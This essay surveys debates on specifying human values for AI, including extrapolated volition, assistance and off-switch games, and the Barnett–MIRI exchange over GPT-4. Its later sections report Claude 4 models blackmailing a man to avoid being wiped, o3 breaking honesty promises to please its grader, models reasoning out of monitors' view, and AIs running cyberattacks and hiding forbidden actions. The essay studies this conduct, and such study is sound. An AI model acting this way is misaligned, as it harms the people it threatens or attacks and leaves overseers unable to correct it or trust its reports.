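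Designers who used coherent extrapolated volition would not have to list human values, but they would have to specify how to extrapolate them. In Fred's case, the procedure has to treat his belief about hatred as his own and the hatred as a flaw. Most people would agree with that, but observing Fred can't establish it, because he has both the belief and the hatred. Yudkowsky proposed that people's extrapolated selves should also judge how the extrapolation is done. That helps only if the initial procedure is roughly right. A procedure that strengthened Fred's hatred might produce a Fred who approved of the change. Yudkowsky accepted that a good starting procedure was necessary, and thought programmers could test and adjust one over several years.

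### Doubts about idealised values

Muehlhauser and Helm saw several advantages in *idealised values*, the values a person would hold under better conditions. A machine that used them would allow for moral progress beyond what people want today. Reflection might also make a person's preferences simpler and more consistent. For example, someone who could choose their own desires might stop wanting regular doses of ice cream. Different people's values might also become more similar. A person who wants to worship Jesus and another who wants to worship Allah would have less to disagree about if both learned that neither exists.

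Most of these are possibilities, as Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge by repeatedly writing "may". Reflection could also make values more complicated, since people often find more to care about as they learn more. The religious example assumes that both believers are wrong, and even if they are, they might later disagree about something else.

Muehlhauser and Helm left the hardest questions open: which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to extrapolate, how far those values would converge, and whether a machine could do the calculation without unacceptable harm. Soares explained that the calculation could do harm because a machine that predicts people's conclusions by simulating them in great detail might create conscious simulated people. Muehlhauser and Helm also returned to the question of fragility, asking how well human values would survive a slightly wrong extrapolation.

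The philosopher David Sobel raised a more basic objection to ideal-preference theories in 1994. To judge which life would be best for someone, the idealised person has to know what living each possible life is like. But some lives depend on not knowing about others. An Amish farmer's life, for example, may be partly defined by never having lived in a modern city, and someone who remembers doing so can't experience it in the same way. Trying the lives one after another doesn't solve this, because memories of the earlier lives affect how the person experiences the later ones. If those memories are erased each time, the person can't compare the lives until all the memories return at once, and it is unclear why anyone should trust a judgement made in that condition.

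Sobel also pointed out that the idealised person might see ordinary human life as many people see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that their real self would be better off dead. Railton's example of Lonnie avoids these problems because Lonnie lacks only one fact about milk. Correcting one fact is much easier to defend than the wholesale improvement of people that a machine would need to plan humanity's future.

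Soares also saw a danger in searching for what people would conclude after reflection. To save computing power, a machine might skip simulating years of reflection and look for moral arguments that bring its operators to a stable view. A powerful search for arguments that people later approve of could find ones that cause psychotic breakdowns or religious conversions. Designers could allow only valid arguments, but they would then have to define validity. They couldn't safely ask the operators which arguments were valid, since an extremely persuasive bad argument might convince them it was good.

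Yudkowsky was tentative about his proposal from the beginning, and wrote in 2004 that he might scrap it the following year. He kept the idea as a description of what an ideal machine would do. But in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* he called it unworkable for a first attempt at advanced AI, because he thought that what the machine would have to learn was too complicated to teach without a chance to fail and try again.

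Bostrom's 2014 book classed coherent extrapolated volition as a form of what he called *indirect normativity*, in which designers specify how to find the right standard and leave the machine to find it. He reasoned that a superintelligence would be better than they are at such questions. He also considered telling the machine to do whatever is morally right. That would remove the need to decide whose wishes count, but the right action might be one that nearly everybody would hate, such as turning all available matter, including people, into minds that feel only bliss. There might also be no objectively right action. A year later, Soares found it hard to identify technical work on indirect normativity that anyone could usefully do yet.

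### A machine that is unsure of its goal

Stuart Russell, who had helped to develop inverse reinforcement learning, proposed in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences. The machine should start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

The formal version came earlier, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which described what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. A robot that sees someone reaching for coffee every morning learns to bring them coffee, without copying their desire for it.

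Because they share a reward, the person has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, the two make office supplies. The person can make two items, while the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would do best to make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.04. A robot that assumes they are working alone would infer only that they prefer paperclips, perhaps strongly, and would make 90 of them:

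total = 1.04 + 90 × 0.52 = 47.84

If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04 on their own work. A robot that recognises this as a lesson will make 50 of each:

total = 1 + 50 × 0.52 + 50 × 0.48 = 51

When a person acts partly to teach a robot, the robot can learn more from their behaviour than from a plain record of choices. But this requires correct assumptions about whether and how the person is teaching. If the robot treated a habitual action as a lesson, it would infer the wrong preferences.

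The same approach gives a machine a reason to let people turn it off. Ordinarily it has a reason to stop them because, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with three options: carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or tell a person about the plan and wait for them to either allow it or switch the robot off.

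Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the person if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and that switching off is worth 0. With these invented numbers, the robot's expected scores are:

| Robot's belief about the plan | Act at once | Wait, if the person never errs | Wait, if the person errs 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% likely to be good | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 99% likely to be good | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Certain to be good | 10 | 10 | 9 |

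A person who never errs will switch the robot off only if its plan is bad, so the robot loses nothing by waiting for the person's decision. It gains whenever it has any doubt that the plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general. The gain shrinks as the robot grows more confident, and when the person can err, a confident robot does better to ignore the off switch.

That is sometimes the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise defines good behaviour relative to the circumstances. It drops an earlier requirement that machines should never cause people to request a shutdown, because it might be better for a machine to encourage one if its actions would lead to catastrophe.

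But the robot has to judge whether it is dealing with a toddler or a sensible adult, because if it treats a sensible adult as confused, it will override them for what it takes to be their own good. The assistance game therefore needs a model of human error as much as ordinary value inference does. *Human Control* (2023) proves that such a machine will accept shutdown under several conditions, including that people never request an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows whatever they have observed. A person who panics, or who has noticed something the machine missed, would violate one of these conditions.

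### When the machine has learned all it can

The best-known objection, called *fully updated deference*, came from MIRI. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply to Russell's research centre at Berkeley. A machine defers because people know something about their preferences that it doesn't. It learns a little more each time someone tries to switch it off. Once it has learned everything it can from people, it learns nothing more from further attempts to switch it off, and from then on it will act like a machine with a fixed goal.

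A far-sighted machine might stop deferring even sooner. If it expects to learn what people want and then pursue it better than they could, being switched off today would prevent this. It may do better to keep running, finish learning by watching people, and then act.

This is harmless if the machine ends up with the right values, since there would then be little reason to switch it off. The danger arises when the right values were never among those it considered. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't sure what that colour is. It will try to learn more about people's preferences, but nothing it learns about colours will make it reconsider making paperclips. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs simple cases in which a programmer's error in the machine's model of human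 reward removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

Making the machine's uncertainty about its goal permanent doesn't give it a reason to defer to people. If nothing people do is evidence of which goal is right, then neither is their reaching for the off switch. The machine would choose whatever does best on average across the possible goals. For example, if it couldn't determine whether people wanted paperclips or staples, it might fill half the universe with each.

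Defenders of assistance games can reply that the fault lies in the machine's list of possible goals. If the machine starts by giving some probability to every goal that a computer program could express, it won't have ruled out the right one. This answers the paperclip example, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. Even unlimited learning won't single out the right goal unless the designers supply a good assumption about the mistakes people make.

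The objection is therefore strongest against the hope that uncertainty alone will keep a machine safe forever. A machine that is still learning has good reasons to ask before acting, and designers could use that time to improve its model of people. Carey argued that obedience to shutdown commands should also rely on fewer assumptions, such as only that one small, verified part of the program works correctly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown command to the assistance game as an "emergency stop" whose value doesn't depend on the task. The machine could then stop without first concluding that its plan was bad.

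### Norms for particular roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find it far from clear how anyone could put coherent extrapolated volition into practice. They would align each system with standards that suit its role, negotiated by the people the system affects, rather than search for one set of preferences to maximise.

They argue that developers already do something like this but call it learning people's preferences. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer for harmlessness is judging whether it meets a standard, which may have little to do with what they would enjoy reading. Some companies also write such standards down in a constitution for the chatbot.

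Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a general-purpose AI assistant on the ideal of a good human assistant. Such an AI doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that they want the same things at work and at home. If someone is torn between two careers that they can't rank, it helps them understand the options and leaves the choice to them. It puts a person's values ahead of a passing request, lets those values change and doesn't manipulate the person. It also refuses to help them hurt others. If Mary asked for cake, the assistant might remind her that she had wanted to cut down, then order the cake if she still wanted it.

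Negotiating standards is different from adding up preferences. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that could produce copyrighted stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the copyright holders might deserve a veto. If most raters fail to notice a form of discrimination, averaging their ratings will teach the system to ignore it too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people the harm affects most, who also tend to know more about it.

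Using role-specific standards makes the specification problem smaller for narrow roles. A system that plans journeys needs standards for cost, time and comfort, but not for broader questions such as the meaning of life. A general assistant's role covers most of what people do, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they can't give a definitive account of its standards. They also accept that it isn't obvious how to tell legitimate changes in a person's values from illegitimate ones, which an assistant must do to avoid manipulating people. The evidence still comes from fallible people, and trusting some raters over others is a normative assumption, though one that everybody can see and dispute.

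Reaching agreement also takes considerable time and effort. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) shares the ideal of rules that the affected people would agree to, but proposes that AI systems approximate it with less demanding methods when time and computing power are short. It assumes that agreements aim at mutual benefit and measures this by people's preferences or welfare, so preferences again serve as the test of a good norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could accept this up to a point, since they regard reported preferences as information about what matters, but not as the final standard.

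A harder reply concerns the powerful optimisers that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind. If developers turn the ideal of a good assistant into a score for such a machine to maximise, it will look for ways to score well without being a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend learned rewards only for systems with a limited scope, where they expect a flawed reward to do limited damage. They also argue that advanced AI need not maximise a utility function, and they picture many systems with different roles instead of one that plans for everybody. Their proposal is more practical than coherent extrapolated volition if AI develops that way, but it offers much less protection if one developer builds a machine that can act far outside its role.

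## Whether language models undermine the specification argument

Today's chatbots have something like the common sense that Muehlhauser and Helm's genie lacks. If asked whether a gas explosion is a good way to get an elderly mother out of a burning building, they will say no and explain why.

Whether this weakens the case against handwritten goals depends on what the machine does with its knowledge. There are three abilities that are easy to confuse:

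- predicting what people would judge to be good or bad
- reporting those judgements honestly on request, so that people or another program can use them
- acting on those judgements when choosing what to do

A machine can have some of these abilities without the others. A confidence trickster predicts a victim's wishes very well and uses that knowledge to rob them. A machine that knew people would hate its plan could lie about it or refuse to answer. It could also give honest ratings when asked and still choose its own plans by a different standard.

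### Barnett's argument

In October 2023 the writer Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, should make MIRI's researchers more hopeful. His argument has four premises:

1. MIRI's writers expected two separate difficulties: producing a function that rates outcomes roughly as people would, and making an AI pursue outcomes with high ratings.
2. They thought the function would be hard to produce, mainly because human values are complex.
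3. GPT-4 is close to being such a function, because it can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person and will do so on request.
4. A function that judges as well as an ordinary person is good enough.

If all this is true, part of the problem was easier than MIRI expected, so MIRI should now think alignment as a whole is easier than it did before. The important point for Barnett was that GPT-4 states its judgements openly. He expected that people would soon be able to show a model an outcome, ask how good it was and use the answer as a "human value function". He did not claim that alignment is easy or that GPT-4 cares about people. He also did not claim that MIRI had expected machines to have trouble understanding human values, though several of his critics read him that way.

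Barnett also thought that GPT-4 generally does what its users mean, even when that differs from what they literally say. He contrasted this with a 2017 talk in which Soares used a scene from *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI, but Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at similar tasks.

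Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Soares had used the broom to show how hard it is to rank possible states of the world so that a machine maximising the ranking would fill the cauldron and do no serious harm. The broom's problem was never that it misunderstood the words "fill" and "cauldron". A chatbot that fills cauldrons sensibly does not maximise anything as thoroughly as that machine would, so its success doesn't show that anyone has found such a ranking.

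### What the early texts say

Much of the dispute was about what MIRI had written. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, complaining that people were misrepresenting it as a prediction that superintelligences would struggle to understand human values. He pointed out that the essay's Outcome Pump isn't an AI, which suggests the essay wasn't about what AI can't understand.

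In a longer reply, Yudkowsky explained the essay's point in terms of information. Before a machine could safely grant a wish, its preferences would need to contain a certain number of bits, where one bit can record the answer to a yes-or-no question. He suggested a few tens of thousands, with 13,333 as an example, and thought that any number between a hundred and a billion would pose much the same problem. Supplying them might even be as easy as typing in 13,333 yes-or-no answers, but they have to go into the machine's preferences, and having them in its predictions is not enough. If asked in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict what people would say about the burning building, he would have answered "OBVIOUSLY yes".

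The essay supports this reading. It concludes that "the only safe genie is a genie that shares all your judgment criteria", and a genie can know someone's criteria without sharing them. Soares likewise warned in the abstract of his 2015 paper that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended".

Other MIRI texts support Barnett. Soares also wrote in his paper that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task", a claim about getting judgements out of a machine that already has them. In the 2017 talk, he thought the critical work was mostly "in designing an effective value learning process" and in connecting the result correctly to the part of the system that chooses actions. An Arbital page described an ideal function that would take a physical description of the universe and return its true value to humanity.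 According to the page, this "probably solves the whole problem", given how good a superintelligence would be at working out the facts. Bensinger nonetheless wrote that he didn't think MIRI had ever considered an explicit function of this kind an important part of the problem, which is hard to reconcile with that page.

So Barnett seems to be right that MIRI treated specifying human values as a hard problem in its own right, and Yudkowsky seems to be right that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to be bad at predicting people. But GPT-4 fell far short of the function described on the Arbital page. That function would have to evaluate any physical state of the universe and return humanity's true values "in all its glory", whereas GPT-4 gave ordinary opinions about situations described in words.

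### Understanding came early

Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach GPT-4's level of language ability so early, before it could match humans at science in general. He called this "an update to some of our models of AI". Yudkowsky had praised someone's comment in an old online discussion that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that were true, there would be little time between the first machine that understood people and the first that could overpower them.

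This matters because Bostrom worried that by the time a machine could understand human values, it might resist having its motives changed. One of Yudkowsky's critics called this the "old paradox" and argued that events had resolved it. Models now understand a great deal about human values, and people can still retrain them or turn them off, so designers can use that understanding in training. This is probably the best reason to accept Barnett's conclusion, even for someone who rejects his account of what MIRI believed.

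Yudkowsky was slightly encouraged that language models might be central to advanced AI, because English sentences might then play an essential part in a machine's thinking. But these models are built with deep learning, and he saw its success as a much larger reason for pessimism, because deep learning produces systems whose workings are very hard to understand.

### Phoning a friend

One commenter summarised Barnett's view as saying that a programmer could now specify roughly human values with the instruction "and now call GPT and ask it what's good". Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. As plain text, the instruction takes about 300 bits, far fewer than 13,333, because the model already contains the rest of the information.

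Bensinger replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what's good would be just as short. Nobody thinks telephones solved part of the alignment problem, so he asked what GPT-4 could do that phoning a moral philosopher could not.

Barnett's defenders answered that a person on the phone would be slower and less intelligent than the machine seeking advice, and would not know enough about each decision. A language model could be part of the machine and share its knowledge of the world. One commenter compared such a model to an adviser as smart as the person asking and "directly plugged into your brain".

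These are good reasons to think that a machine could consult a language model about every decision, which it could not do with a philosopher, but they do not show that it would follow the advice. If its goal conflicted with the advice, it would have no more reason to follow a built-in language model than a philosopher on the phone.

Bensinger also expected good preferences to be harder to instil than true beliefs, because reality "bites back" when a machine believes something false. If it reasons badly about human psychology, it will probably make mistakes in other subjects too, and training will tend to correct them. But a machine that doesn't care about people may be just as good at astrophysics as one that does.

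A commenter objected that trainers can penalise bad preferences as well as factual errors. If half of the training examples reward good behaviour, the machine loses as much by behaving badly as by getting facts wrong. Bensinger responded by describing a hypothetical AI whose trainers want it to make as much diamond as possible, but which has come to want to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. If it believes making diamond is the best way to get what it wants, perhaps because its programmers want diamond, it will make diamond and earn the same rewards as an AI that wants diamond for its own sake. Training therefore won't favour one over the other.

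### Ordinary judgements or idealised ones

One participant pointed out that some of the disagreement came from two meanings of "human values". Barnett mostly meant the answers people give when asked what is good, while MIRI's writers often meant idealised values, as in coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 could give the ordinary answers, but to find the idealised values an AI would have to develop new moral ideas, which the participant thought would be about as hard as making scientific discoveries. The participant also doubted that idealised values were a coherent notion.

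The early texts use both meanings. The 2007 essay refers to the information that "suffices to describe all the judgments you would make", which, as Barnett noted, sounds like an ordinary person's judgements. A year later, Yudkowsky wrote that a word like "good" has boundaries that "can't be fully delineated in any training data", because the future will contain cases people haven't imagined and would have to argue about.

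Barnett thought avoiding a catastrophe should not require idealised values. He quoted Yudkowsky's 2022 statement of a minimal goal: "please don't disassemble literally everyone with probability roughly 1". An ordinary person's moral judgement is more than good enough to rule out disassembling everyone.

Soares replied that answering moral questions was never the hard part. A model may correctly answer that someone with a flat tyre should call an ambulance for a woman in labour, but designers need "concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for". When Barnett asked whether ordinary people could identify such concepts, Soares said they could not, at least directly, but that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly by telling the machine to pursue whatever they would choose after proper deliberation. He expected much worse results if the machine instead followed a language model's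 imitation of their deliberation, because small flaws in the imitation would grow into large differences in the outcome.

Soares also proposed a test in which researchers would train a model only on data from before 1991, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it came up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition. He predicted that the next generation of models would not.

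Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, is less pessimistic about what current models would value on reflection. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he judged most current models "pretty well aligned". He thought the choice between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human would be close, and that he would probably choose Claude's. This is one expert's impression, since nobody can calculate either volition. Hubinger remained very worried about future systems.

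Even a function that nearly always gives good answers might fail under strong optimisation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a top rating to one terrible plan in every million. If someone asks it about 100 plans, the chance that any of them is one of these is about 0.01%. If an optimiser searches 10 million plans, the chance is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

If the bad plan's rating is higher than any good plan's, the optimiser will choose it. Testing the model on a few thousand moral questions would probably not reveal the problem.

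Another commenter thought that a model with a good understanding of people would avoid this, because people value not taking any single aim too far. This would help with plans the model identifies as extreme, but an optimiser could still find plans whose harm the model fails to detect. The commenter's argument is therefore stronger for systems that consider a few plans than for those that search millions.

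### Goals in ordinary English

AI companies have gone back to writing down how they want machines to behave. Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should act and explains why. OpenAI's Model Spec is a similar document for its models, and covers whose instructions should take priority when they conflict. Both are forms of direct specification, but they are written in ordinary English, which the systems that learn from them can already interpret fairly well.

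This largely removes the translation problem that Bostrom described. A constitution doesn't have to define happiness in terms of memory registers, because the model has learned a usable concept of happiness from human writing. It also doesn't need a separate rule for every case. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training Claude on Anthropic's constitution improves its behaviour in test dilemmas that the constitution doesn't directly mention.

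Yudkowsky doubted that a language model could learn the most important goals from human writing. He wanted a powerful machine to be corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, and to have a low impact on the world. He thought the training data wouldn't contain these goals, because they aren't human values. A commenter replied that people do write about them, and that corrigibility is much like continuing to do what certain people say.

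One of the instructions that Kutasov and colleagues used gives that reply some support. It tells Claude to argue openly against rules it finds unjust while "ultimately defaulting to humans to make the final decision". The instruction leaves plenty of cases unclear, but it puts much of what Yudkowsky wanted into words that a model can understand.

Developers use a written constitution to produce training examples and to grade answers, and the training then changes the model. The constitution is therefore still not the machine's goal in the way that a utility function would be, and developers can't read the trained model to see whether it adopted the constitution's aims.

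### Whether Claude acts on what it knows

Kutasov and colleagues began with a failure in the Claude 4 models. In a fictional test, an AI whose stated goal is to serve American interests learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. In a typical example, the model wrote in its reasoning that this "could be considered blackmail" but went ahead because it considered the stakes high. It could predict how people would judge the threat, but that did not stop it from making one.

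The researchers tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4. They then measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word:

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
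| Similar examples that include ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the advice examples, a user faces the dilemma and Claude helps them think it through. These conversations resembled the tests much less than the other examples did, yet they worked just as well with far less text. The resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

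To make the advice examples, Claude wrote an answer and then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. Bensinger had asked for a specific way in which language ability would help with alignment, and this is one, because the model used its own understanding of a written standard to produce the examples that made it behave better.

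In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In tests of this kind of training on a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores for its attempts at tasks.

These results support Barnett because they show that a text in ordinary English can change how a model acts in situations the text doesn't mention. They also support his critics, because Claude already understood blackmail but still needed further training before it reliably refused to use it. Even thousands of examples of good behaviour had little effect until they included the reasons for it.

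Good results on a test can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on cases like those in a blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Models, including Opus 4.5, also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. A model can therefore describe the intended character accurately without fully adopting it.

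Opus 4.5 itself scored 0% on the tests, but Kutasov and colleagues could not rule out harmful behaviour in situations they hadn't tested. They also didn't think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

### Pleasing the grader

Bensinger's diamond example raises the possibility that a model behaves well in training only because good behaviour earns rewards. Researchers can't usually detect this by watching the model, because a model that shared its developers' aims would behave the same way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the difference by changing what a model believes about its grader.

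Two copies of the same model were trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second learned the reverse. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows its developers, and the second should be more honest if it follows the grader.

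The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and had to break the promise to complete a coding task. They ran each copy about 300 times, and it broke its promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
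|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on its prediction of what the grader wanted. The choice to be honest or not was often explicit in its written reasoning, so this behaviour did not come from an error about what its developers preferred.

Højmark and colleagues found the same effect beyond honesty when they instilled beliefs about harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and OpenAI's leadership as training went on. When the documents set users against the leadership instead, its preference between them changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers also trained three versions of another model, each to please a different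 authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time.

Before reading any of the documents, the late version of o3 already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. The documents about task completion therefore barely changed its behaviour, while the others made it far more honest. The versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the experiments covered only coding. Safety training might have reduced the effect, but Højmark and colleagues raise the possibility that it might only have taught the model that graders reward good behaviour.

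This is the strongest evidence of the three for Barnett's critics. It shows that reinforcement learning can produce a model that knows what its developers want but does what it expects the grader to reward, much like the AI that wanted digits of pi. It also suggests a weakness in using a model to report human values, since such a model might give the moral ratings it expects a grader to reward instead of honest ones.

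Barnett could reply that the experiment concerns whether an AI would pursue the right goal, a question he had set aside. This is fair, but his conclusion was about alignment as a whole. If a model's honesty depends on what it predicts will be rewarded, a good account of human values removes less of the overall difficulty than he suggested.

### Thinking that people can't read

Both Barnett's hope for an open value function and Yudkowsky's slight encouragement about language models depend on people being able to see what a model thinks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why this is becoming harder. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has moved from a long-term effort to understand them fully towards work that should improve safety within about 18 months.

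One reason is that models may now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In the blackmail test, researchers could see that the model recognised what it was doing because it wrote this down. If a model reached the same decision without writing out its reasoning, researchers would have only its actions and whatever they could find in its internal activity.

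Lindsey also wrote that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in a narrow range of situations. That fits the experience with Sonnet 4.5 better than it fits the success of the advice examples. But Lindsey's post describes a team's priorities, not an experiment, so it can't establish how common each result is.

In his answer to Yudkowsky, Barnett asked how capable AI would have to become before problems like those in the Outcome Pump story appeared. He imagined a model that could do long computer-based tasks as well as a person in the top 1%, and pursue goals over several months. He asked whether it would count against Yudkowsky's theory if this model let people shut it down and generally did what they meant, without blatantly misinterpreting or disobeying them.

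Recent models don't fully meet those conditions. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AIs have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. A model that hides such an action probably has some idea that people would object to it.
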